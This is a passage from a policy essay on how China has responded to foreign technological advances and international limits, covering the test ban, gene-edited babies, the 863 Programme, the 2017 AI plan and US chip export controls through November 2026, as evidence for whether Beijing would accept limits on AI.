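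Both governments say they observe the ban in the meantime, and international law obliges countries not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed. But nobody can demand access to China's test site at Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force and on-site inspections begin.

### The alleged secret tests

Since 2019 the US government has suggested in its annual compliance reports that China may be testing in secret. In February 2026 it alleged a specific test on 22 June 2020, when a monitoring station in Kazakhstan, some 450 miles from Lop Nur, recorded a magnitude 2.75 event there. Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

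Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratios of different seismic waves were consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and he had data from only one station, so he could not rule out a natural event. The international organisation that runs the station found two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not identify their cause with confidence.

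Rombach takes the accusation more seriously. The State Department estimates that the explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. But testing in a large underground cavern, known as decoupling, can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of at least 20 to 40. If China did this, the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, too large for the small conventional explosions that the treaty permits in weapons experiments. The second event could have been the cavern collapsing. This reasoning is plausible but somewhat circular, because the yield is suspiciously high only if China used decoupling. Rombach accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

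A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing, although his energy secretary soon played this down. China had declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe activities at the American test site in Nevada, which did not help its case.

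In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US and Chinese governments had been confidentially discussing China's arsenal and suspected nuclear tests (Political Wire, *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests*). The United States has blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect decoupled tests (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

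If the accusation is true, China has broken the ban only with explosions too small for others to detect easily. The international network reliably detects only explosions above about 500 to 1,000 tons of TNT. China would have a strong motive, since it has much less test data than the United States and is developing new warheads. A limit on AI training would have the same weakness if a laboratory could gain something useful from runs too small for inspectors to notice. Even so, nobody has accused China of resuming the much larger explosions it conducted until 1996.

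### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV. The authorities began investigating immediately (Zhang, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*, 2019). A Shenzhen court convicted him on 30 December 2019, by which time a third gene-edited baby had been born. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and also convicted two colleagues (Xinhua's *China Focus*, 2019).

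China banned the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, but only through health ministry rules that carried no specific criminal penalties, so the court convicted the three men of illegal medical practice. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious. The maximum sentence is seven years in the worst cases. In July 2024 the science ministry issued an ethics guideline that rules out clinical research on heritable editing for now but allows laboratory research under ethical review.

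China seems to have responded quickly because of the scandal. The reaction in China and abroad was "fast and widespread", according to Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* (2019), and it threatened the reputation of Chinese science. Officials could easily blame one person, He Jiankui. The court found that he had acted "in the pursuit of fame and profit", as KFF Health News reports, and that his team had forged ethics approvals. It held the trial behind closed doors, so outsiders could learn little about what his university or local officials had known.

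### What Beijing gave up

Heritable gene editing offered China almost no strategic advantage. The edited children would take about 20 years to grow up, and resistance to HIV has no obvious military value. Many other countries also prohibited the practice, so banning it did not put China behind a rival. In the payoff table used earlier for AI, holding back while the United States raced could leave China badly exposed. The United States was not racing to produce gene-edited babies, and China would have lost little even if it had been.

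The He Jiankui case is therefore very weak evidence that Beijing would give up an advantage in AI. It is better evidence that the Chinese state can act quickly against its own researchers when it wants to. But He was one professor with a small team, while powerful investors and officials want the leading AI companies to succeed. Beijing also banned only one use of gene editing and allowed most of the research to continue. An equivalent AI rule would restrict some uses of models without limiting their capability, as China's chatbot rules do.

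The comparison with gene editing also has a timing problem. He Jiankui used forged documents to evade an existing rule, and the state punished him after the babies were born. Punishment may deter other scientists, but it would come too late if a single AI system could cause a disaster. To prevent one, Beijing would have to supervise companies before and during training, as the test ban's monitors watch continuously for explosions.

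The test ban is a better comparison for AI than the limits on gene editing because China gave up something of military value. It is less encouraging about how quickly China would accept a limit, since China agreed to the ban only after testing for almost four years while the United States conducted no tests.

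## Two state plans written in answer to foreign advances: 1986 and 2017

Chinese leaders have twice responded to a foreign technological advance with a large research plan. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping approved the 863 Programme after the United States began work on a shield against nuclear missiles. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, 16 months after a computer program built in London beat one of the world's best go players. Writers have called each episode China's "Sputnik moment", after the satellite that frightened Americans in 1957. But in both cases Chinese scientists or companies had their own reasons for wanting a plan, and Beijing funded a much broader range of technologies than the one that supposedly prompted it.

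### The letter to Deng

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research programme to find ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight. Most people called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) Star Wars, because many of the proposed weapons would have been in orbit. China had particular reason to worry because its missile force was so small. It had worked on missile defences from 1964 until the early 1980s, when it gave up without a working system.

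Seventeen West European countries responded to SDI and to American competition with Eureka, a joint programme of mostly civilian research. Japan drew up a ten-year science policy. According to Kankanews, a Shanghai broadcaster's news site, Chinese officials disagreed about whether to follow. Some wanted to invest heavily at once, while others wanted to wait, developing the economy first and taking technology from abroad in the meantime.

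Space scientists were already using SDI to argue for their own projects, including a space station, which would have done nothing to stop an American missile shield. China Daily's *programs origin began at symposium in hebei* recounts that Ren Xinmin, one of the most influential of these scientists, told a symposium in Hebei province where SDI was discussed that China must have its own astronauts and space station or fall further behind.

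In February 1986 Chen Fangyun, an electronics specialist, visited the optical scientist Wang Daheng at home, and they talked through the night. They then wrote to Deng with Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist, and Yang Jiachi, an expert on spacecraft control. The letter reached Deng on 3 March. Liu (2019), in *863计划*, says they spent more than a month redrafting it, which would mean they started slightly earlier than February. The four men proposed that China follow the new technologies with whatever money and people it could spare. They argued that if it waited 10 or 15 years until it was richer, it would miss its chance, because other countries would not sell it the technologies that mattered most. On 5 March Deng wrote that the matter needed a quick decision.

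RealClearWorld's *China's Green Energy Manhattan Project* (2009) gives the letter a different emphasis, saying the scientists warned that decades of focus on the military had crippled civilian research. This was an unusual complaint from four veterans of the weapons programmes, but by then Deng had put economic growth ahead of the armed forces, and scientists who wanted money needed a case that fit those priorities.

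*China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum, 2003) describes how a military approach to development became embedded in Communist China. In the spring of 1987 Qian Xuesen, the father of China's strategic missile programme, told colleagues to prepare for a century of "intellectual warfare". If countries would now compete over knowledge in general, biotechnology and computing were matters of national security too, and the people who had built the missiles could reasonably claim to know how to organise work in those fields. This argument would have helped the four scientists win funding by pointing to a foreign threat, though they may have believed the threat was as serious as they said.

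### What China paid for

Over the next six months the State Council held seven meetings and consulted more than 200 experts. The outline it issued with the Party on 18 November 1986 covered 15 themes in seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, advanced defence, automation, energy and new materials. Marine technology was added in 1996. Biotechnology came first, which astonished even biologists, because China's modern biotechnology industry had produced nothing as recently as 1980, according to Xinmin Weekly (2019). Deng added the principle that the plan should combine military and civilian work but give priority to civilian work.

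China therefore did not copy SDI, but it did pursue military work. Another Kankanews account lists "lasers" where most lists have "advanced defence". Du Xiangwan (2019), once the programme's chief laser scientist, recalls that some people doubted whether the laser project should continue, and that it survived a national review. *China ASAT Weapons, the Great Game in Space* identifies Project 863-409 as the national effort to develop space interceptors. In January 2007, more than 20 years after the letter, China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile. This was probably the closest thing to a direct Chinese answer to Star Wars, since shooting down the satellites in a space-based shield costs much less than building one.

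When officials asked Wang Ganchang how much the programme would need, he hesitated for a long time and suggested 200 million yuan a year. Deng and the central leadership approved 10 billion yuan in total for work they expected to take about 15 years. Spread evenly over that period, this was about a third of one per cent of the 1986 budget each year. Kankanews equates the total with one-twentieth of all state spending in 1986, but that exaggerates the programme's size by comparing about 15 years of planned funding with a single year's spending.

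The programme may not have received even that much. In CERNET's *High-tech sector to get cash injection* (2001), a science ministry official said it had received 5.7 billion yuan over its first 15 years. That averages 380 million a year, nearly twice what Wang had asked for, but Chinese prices roughly tripled over the period. The article's list of fields omits lasers and defence, so the official's figure may exclude military work. The government then announced 15 billion yuan for 2001 to 2005, about eight times the earlier yearly average.

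Kankanews credits 863 with high-performance computers, hybrid rice, China's part in sequencing the human genome and a particle collider in Beijing. But work on the collider began in 1984, before the letter to Deng, and China sequenced only about one per cent of the genome. In 2001 the official quoted by CERNET gave a more modest example, computer networks for agriculture in 20 provinces. The Chinese accounts can't show how much of this would have happened without 863, in a fast-growing economy with many more engineers.

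Scientists had considerable influence over spending. Expert committees supervised each field, and panels took technical decisions on individual subjects. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* describes a change of purpose after 2001, from following the leaders to "leap-frog" development in selected fields. SDI had helped to start 863, but Chinese leaders had enough other reasons to keep it going after the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 in favour of more limited missile defences. The programme continued until 2016, when the government merged it into a larger research fund.

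### The Soviet Union's two answers

SDI was meant to stop Soviet missiles, and Soviet leaders first tried to match it. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs their decisions from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee. At first neither the political leadership nor the armed forces appreciated the scale of the American plans. The defence industry was more enthusiastic because SDI gave it a chance to advance its own projects.

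A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The industry still proposed a broad programme to match the American one, and the Soviet leadership approved it on 15 July 1985. One half, D-20, covered ground-based missile defences, and the other, SK-1000, covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The technology was to be ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union decided to deploy a full system.

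Much of the programme was older work with a new justification. The ministry responsible for SK-1000 put nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project into it, and even the Mir space station, probably to make their funding more reliable. The government had approved another anti-satellite weapon two weeks after the second American test of a similar one. The weapon's supporters used the established argument that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the United States had, and did not mention SDI.

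The most conspicuous project was Skif, an orbital laser weapon that engineers had been developing since 1976. They still had no suitable laser, so in 1985 the industry received orders to launch a mock-up the following year. But Mikhail Gorbachev was by then trying to negotiate limits on American weapons in space, and a Soviet test would have embarrassed him. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft launched that May, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

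The second Soviet answer is usually called asymmetric, because it aimed to defeat the American system without copying it. In October 1986, two days after a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to counter a space-based shield. The plans that reached the Defence Council in July 1987 included missiles with shorter engine burns, which would give a defender less time to hit them. Other missiles would rotate to spread the heat of a laser, or release more decoys. A parallel programme would attack American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap.

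The Soviet Union never deployed the missile measures, which were a fallback in case arms control failed. Podvig thinks they mattered because they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue nuclear cuts without first getting limits on SDI. Arms control in turn weakened the case for expensive space weapons. A forecaster relying on Moscow's decisions of July 1985 would have expected a race to build weapons in space, but within about two years Soviet leaders had turned to a much cheaper response.

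China never went through the matching phase. It was much poorer than the Soviet Union and was not SDI's main target, and its earlier failure with missile defence had shown how difficult the task was. Like the Soviet defence industry, its scientists used an American programme to get money for work they already wanted to do. The main difference was that Soviet ministries asked for better weapons, while the Chinese scientists asked for support across most of advanced technology. Deng wanted civilian work to come first.

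### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

AlphaGo was a go-playing program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one. Go is a Chinese game, and an often-quoted estimate is that 280 million people in China watched the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, by three games to nil in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He pointed out that the State Council issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie lost.

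But Ke Jie's defeat cannot have caused the plan. Wan Gang, the science minister, told reporters in March 2017, two months before the match, that the government was drafting it. Official interest in AI also predated Lee Sedol's match in Seoul. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015. In July of that year the State Council made AI one of 11 areas of Internet Plus, its programme for spreading internet technology through the economy. Four agencies issued a three-year AI plan under the same programme in May 2016, only two months after Lee's defeat, so they had probably started work on it before the match.

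AlphaGo may still have changed how much priority AI received. Before the Seoul match, AI was one item in China's internet policy. Sixteen months later it had its own national plan, with goals for 2030. But the Obama administration also published two reports on AI in October 2016, one of them a research strategy, and a third in December on the economic effects, so Chinese planners could point to an American strategy as well as AlphaGo's win. Chinese engineers were campaigning too. In December 2016 Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published a paper on what he called "AI 2.0", and several of its themes reappeared in the plan.

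In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured members of China's legislature on AI. In the lecture, translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (2018), he uses AlphaGo as an example of AI that is good at one task, and DeepMind as evidence of the value of long-term basic research. He refers to the policies of the United States, Germany, Japan and other countries when he explains why AI had become a national strategy. This suggests that foreign governments' plans may have worried Chinese officials more than the go matches did, although a lecture given a year later is weak evidence of what the planners were thinking in 2017.

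The State Council set the following goals.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs, with some fields world-leading | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

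The numbers measure the size of an industry, not the capability of its best systems, so a local official could raise them by attracting a camera factory. Tan told the legislators that general AI was still at a very early stage. He called human-level machines the field's "grand ultimate goal", but blamed several of its past slumps on unrealistic targets and recommended setting reasonable goals in stages. The plan is therefore better evidence of a selective response than of a decision to race for AGI, even though its aim for 2030 sounds like such a decision.

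### Pledges, spending and results

The State Council attached no overall budget to the plan. Tan lists four national ministries and the governments of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Jiangsu as having issued their own AI policies. Many local governments also promised money. In January 2018 Beijing announced an AI park costing 13.8 billion yuan. That May, the city of Tianjin announced plans for AI funds worth 100 billion yuan, or about $16 billion.

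Actual spending on research was much lower than these announcements suggested. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, estimated in 2019 that the whole Chinese government, including the armed forces, spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. Tianjin's pledge alone was nearly twice the upper figure, but it was to be spent over several years and mostly on investments in companies. Americans who added up such pledges therefore greatly overestimated what China was spending on AI research each year.

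Much of the promised money was supposed to come through guidance funds. A government agency puts up part of a fund's capital and tries to persuade banks, state-owned companies and private investors to supply the rest. The fund then buys shares in companies in favoured industries. Officials usually announce the fundraising target rather than the amount raised. A later CSET study counted 1,741 guidance funds across all industries by early 2020. They had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43 per cent. Some of that money had not yet been invested because the funds were still looking for suitable companies.

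Tan himself warned the legislators about waste, saying that speculators were taking advantage of AI's popularity and that a bubble might form. China's semiconductor funds had similar problems.

Despite the waste, the state's involvement helped some companies develop new software. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese facial-recognition companies whose police contracts gave them access to a lot of surveillance data with those whose contracts gave them little. The companies with more data went on to develop more software for both commercial customers and the government. The data was in effect a state subsidy that, unlike a grant, the companies could use more than once.

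In 2024 the same economists and Wenwei Peng compared state and private venture capital. State funds invested in more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker at first. But these companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often followed the state funds. This is evidence that officials didn't simply waste the money, although fast growth is easier from a low base, and a company with a local government as a shareholder may win local contracts more easily.

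Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) compared China's AI potential with that of the United States, using an index built from measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 and the United States 33, and China was ahead only in access to data. The scores depend on how Ding weighted the parts, but they were a useful corrective at a time when many Americans had taken the goals for 2030 as a description of what China could already do.

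The plan has succeeded on the State Council's own measure. The industry ministry put the core AI industry at about 500 billion yuan in 2022, which exceeded the 2025 target three years early, though officials have much freedom to decide which companies to count. The results at the frontier were less impressive. Chinese companies became very strong in facial recognition, which the plan had favoured and the police wanted to buy, but the release of ChatGPT in 2022 still surprised the country. Researchers at Google had published the design behind today's language models in June 2017, a month before the State Council issued its plan. No planner could have known how important that design would become, and targets for industrial output gave local governments little reason to bet on it.

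### How long the response took

The two cases are often thought to follow the same sequence: a foreign demonstration, an expert petition, a central plan, local over-investment and uneven results. The table shows how well each case fits.

| Step | 863 Programme | AI plan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign demonstration | SDI, March 1983 | AlphaGo's win in Seoul, March 2016 |
| Expert petition | March 1986, almost three years later | Proposals from March 2015, a year before the match |
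| Central plan | November 1986, eight and a half months after the letter | July 2017, 16 months after the match |
| Local over-investment | Not a marked feature, since money came mainly from the centre | Large pledges within 6 to 10 months |
| Results | Uneven over about 15 years | Industry target for 2025 passed by 2022, but behind at the frontier |

The two cases match most closely in the middle of the sequence, where experts promoted a programme and the central government turned it into a list of fields much longer than the foreign advance required. The other steps are less regular. The petitions for AI began before AlphaGo was famous, so the match probably strengthened an existing campaign. Local over-investment occurred mainly in the 2017 case, when provincial governments were richer and had guidance funds to spend.

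The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* gives other examples of American advances that spurred Chinese technology. The Gulf War of 1991 showed Chinese officers that their forces were decades behind. An American spy plane that landed on Hainan Island in 2001 and Edward Snowden's disclosures of 2013 revealed how much the United States could intercept. These episodes helped accelerate China's work on satellite navigation and cyber warfare. But they cannot show how often Beijing responds to foreign advances, because historians are more likely to remember the advances that led to a programme than those Beijing ignored, which left no plan behind.

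The timing of both plans also gives reason to doubt that China would respond immediately to an American breakthrough in AI. Deng approved the scientists' letter in two days, but it reached him almost three years after the foreign advance that prompted it, and the detailed plan took most of another year. The 2017 plan came more than a year after the Seoul match, even though the government already had AI policies to build on. A delay of this length mattered little when the goal was 15 years away. If AI were improving as quickly as Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo expect, the American lead could change several times before the State Council finished its consultations. Beijing would then need a faster measure than a national plan, such as ordering a few companies to pool their chips.

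## US chip controls and China's drive for self-reliance

Beijing wrote its plans of 1986 and 2017 after other countries had moved ahead of China. Since 2018 the United States has also tried to hold China back by denying its companies advanced chips and the machines that make them. Responding to these controls is different from responding to another country's lead, because a government may tolerate being second and still refuse to depend on a rival that can cut off its supplies. Beijing's response to the controls also does not show how it would react to an American pause, since Washington was restricting Chinese companies and not its own.

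### From ZTE to the H200

The first shock came in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from selling to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It relied so heavily on American chips that it stopped most of its operations within weeks. Donald Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine.

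Huawei, a much larger company, got no such reprieve. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which meant that suppliers needed a licence to send it American technology. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped supplying Huawei.

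In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to anyone in China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then made weaker versions for China that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration banned sales to China of one of these, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The formal policy followed in January. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, and the chips had to pass through the United States for independent tests and a 25 per cent tariff.

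The table sets the main American measures beside what Beijing did next, although some of the Chinese steps also had other causes.

| Date | US measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ban on sales to ZTE | Negotiations to save the company; speeches on "core technology" |
| May 2019 | Huawei placed on the Entity List | Second national chip fund in October; an export control law in 2020 |
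| October 2022 | Country-wide limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Partial ban on the US chipmaker Micron in May 2023; export licences for gallium and germanium announced in July |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips | Export licences for graphite, three days later |
| December 2024 | More equipment and companies covered | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, one day later |
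| April–July 2025 | H20 banned, then allowed | Pressure on companies not to buy it |
| September 2025 | Controls extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Much wider rare-earth controls, ten days later |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 allowed | Few imports permitted, starting in August 2026 |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips in other countries | Threat of countermeasures; pause on the mineral ban extended |

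### Minerals as a bargaining tool

Beijing took almost nine months to respond to the October 2022 rules by restricting mineral exports, but only one day to do so after the December 2024 rules. By then it had the legal powers and a list of materials ready. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (The Straits Times, 2026). Manufacturers use these materials in products ranging from semiconductors to military equipment.

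The rare-earth controls had more to do with trade. Beijing imposed the first set, on seven elements, in April 2025 after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). It imposed a wider set in October, soon after Washington extended its export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The October controls included case-by-case reviews of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. When Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of that month, the United States suspended the subsidiary rule for a year and China suspended its October controls. In November, China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

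Beijing used this obstruction mainly to bargain. If it had wanted to slow American AI as an end in itself, it would probably have kept the bans after Washington eased its own measures. The suspensions were only partial, since exporters still need licences for these minerals and China still forbids sales to the US military.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay by a critic of the controls, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were nearing AGI with chips from Taiwan, it might take action against the island that it would not otherwise have considered. China has not attacked Taiwan in eight years of controls, but Beijing has probably never believed that AGI was that close, so the warning remains untested.

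### Did the controls cause the investment?

Critics say the controls created the Chinese competition they were meant to prevent. Kyle Chan told Brookings that the controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but have led China to push harder to build its own supply chain, from chemicals and design software to lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. He doubts that any country has ever tried to reproduce so much of the industry. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, asks whether Xi would have found enough domestic support for such costly investment without American pressure, and says we may never know.

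But China was pursuing self-reliance in chips well before the ZTE ban of 2018. A national science plan of 2006 made chipmaking equipment one of its 16 major projects. By 2013 China was spending more than $200 billion a year on imported chips, about as much as on imported oil, and in 2014 the government created a national fund to invest in the industry. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in 2015, set a target of producing 70 per cent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. In 2016 Xi called dependence on others for core technology the greatest hidden danger in China's internet sector.

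The size of the national fund's three rounds offers one way to test the two claims.

| Round | Capital (yuan) | Share of that year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 139 billion | 0.22% |
| October 2019 | 204 billion | 0.21% |
| May 2024 | 344 billion | 0.25% |

The second round looks like a reply to the Huawei ban, since it came five months later. However, Bloomberg had reported in March 2018, about six weeks before the ZTE ban, that officials were trying to raise as much as 200 billion yuan for it. The third round is better evidence for the critics, because it was 68 per cent larger and included money from the big state banks for the first time. Even so, it was less than a fifth larger than the first as a share of the economy. If the controls had transformed Beijing's priorities, one might expect a bigger jump. (The funds are only part of the state's support, which also includes tax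 breaks, cheap loans and local money.)

Spending on equipment reacted much more sharply. SEMI, the industry's trade association, put sales of chipmaking equipment in China at $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and almost $50 billion in 2024. Much of this was probably stockpiling by companies that feared further bans.

The controls also changed what Chinese customers bought. In 2021, seven years after China set up its first national chip fund, Chinese-owned companies made less than 7 per cent by value of the chips that China used, according to the research firm IC Insights. Subsidies could help a company to design an AI chip, but Alibaba and Tencent still had good reason to buy Nvidia's better ones. That reason has weakened as Washington has made the supply of Nvidia's chips scarce or unreliable. After the rule of November 2026, Tencent considered moving up to half of its budget for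 Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, so the shift could be worth about 15 billion yuan. By comparison, the third national fund would supply about 69 billion yuan a year to the whole industry if it were invested over five years.

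Both sides are therefore partly right. Beijing had already decided to build a chip industry and would have spent heavily on it anyway, but the controls gave that industry customers who had preferred to buy American chips. Lifting every control would probably not persuade Beijing to give up the goal, although it might help American firms win back some of those customers.

### What China can make

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and Huawei's figure for 2026 was only a plan.

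Figures for the whole industry can mislead because they combine advanced chips with simple ones for cars and household appliances. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, reported capacity across every kind of chip it makes equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month in September 2026, up 10 per cent in a year, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in the same article, names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

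Those machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to sell one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Huawei was coordinating thousands of engineers across companies and research institutes.

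The project's participants compared it to the Manhattan Project. This effort to make chips without foreign help may be the closest thing to a Chinese crash programme that outsiders have found in AI. Even if it succeeds, it will do little for Chinese laboratories before 2028. Chan expects them to rely in the meantime on connecting many weaker chips and making their models more efficient.

### Turning down permitted chips

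China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 was the first sign that it would not buy everything Washington allowed. Within weeks of Washington's July decision to allow sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from ordering the chip. In September the regulator told the largest Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia model designed for China.

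Beijing found the H200 harder to refuse. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but the first deliveries reached the mainland only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If that figure is right, the stockpile equalled Huawei's planned 2026 output of its best chip, which is less powerful than the H200.

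The figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter to 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 on China's unofficial market. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 64,000 chips, so either most of the stockpile must have been sold in other quarters or still be unsold, or the figure is too high.

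Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips. By the end of October the unofficial price of a server had tripled to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. But the government was holding back, for several possible reasons.

One risk of buying American chips was dependence on Washington, which had banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months. The January policy on the H200 followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that it would last. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

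Beijing also wanted to protect the market for Chinese chips. Huawei and its competitors need orders to pay for better designs, and they need programmers to write software for their chips instead of Nvidia's. In July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should use Chinese chips where possible for inference (running a finished model). Chinese chips can already do much of that work.

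Security fears probably mattered less. Beijing approved American chips for its leading AI companies, which it would hardly have done if it believed the chips contained serious backdoors. It may also have been holding out for better chips, but there is little evidence of this.

The refusal also limited Chinese companies less than it seems, because they had other ways to use American chips. Computing power rented abroad supplied an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing, and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent, according to an Institute for Progress analysis cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Some of the rented chips were newer than the H200. Beijing seems to have objected mainly to American chips filling data centres in China.

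Even so, leaders who expected the next two years of frontier AI to decide the balance of power would have let in every H200 they could get. Fear of another American ban would have been a reason to buy quickly, as Chinese chipmakers did with foreign equipment in 2023 and 2024, so it does not explain Beijing's caution. Equipment helps China make its own chips, whereas imported AI chips compete with them, and Beijing treated the two very differently.

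This is fairly strong evidence that in 2026 Beijing put long-term independence ahead of the fastest possible progress at the frontier. It doesn't show that Beijing was indifferent to the frontier, since officials approved the H200 only for training. They could also still let in the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they could not buy. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The limit is equal to about 750 H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries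 of Chinese companies and requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects of passing chips on to China.

Unusually for an export control, the rule also affects chips already delivered. Data centres that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or stop serving them, as Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* explains. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes further limits on whose chip designs foreign factories may manufacture without a licence. TSMC suspended some Chinese designers' orders for advanced chips.

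The effects were quick. "It sets everyone back in China," said Martin Lau, the president of Tencent. Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company also known as Z.ai, missed its November date for a new flagship model. Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia and warned that its major releases might come more than a year apart instead of every six months. The big companies are moving to domestic chips, but Chinese factories cannot make enough to fully replace what they have lost. Chinese cloud companies' total investment in AI is likely to slow.

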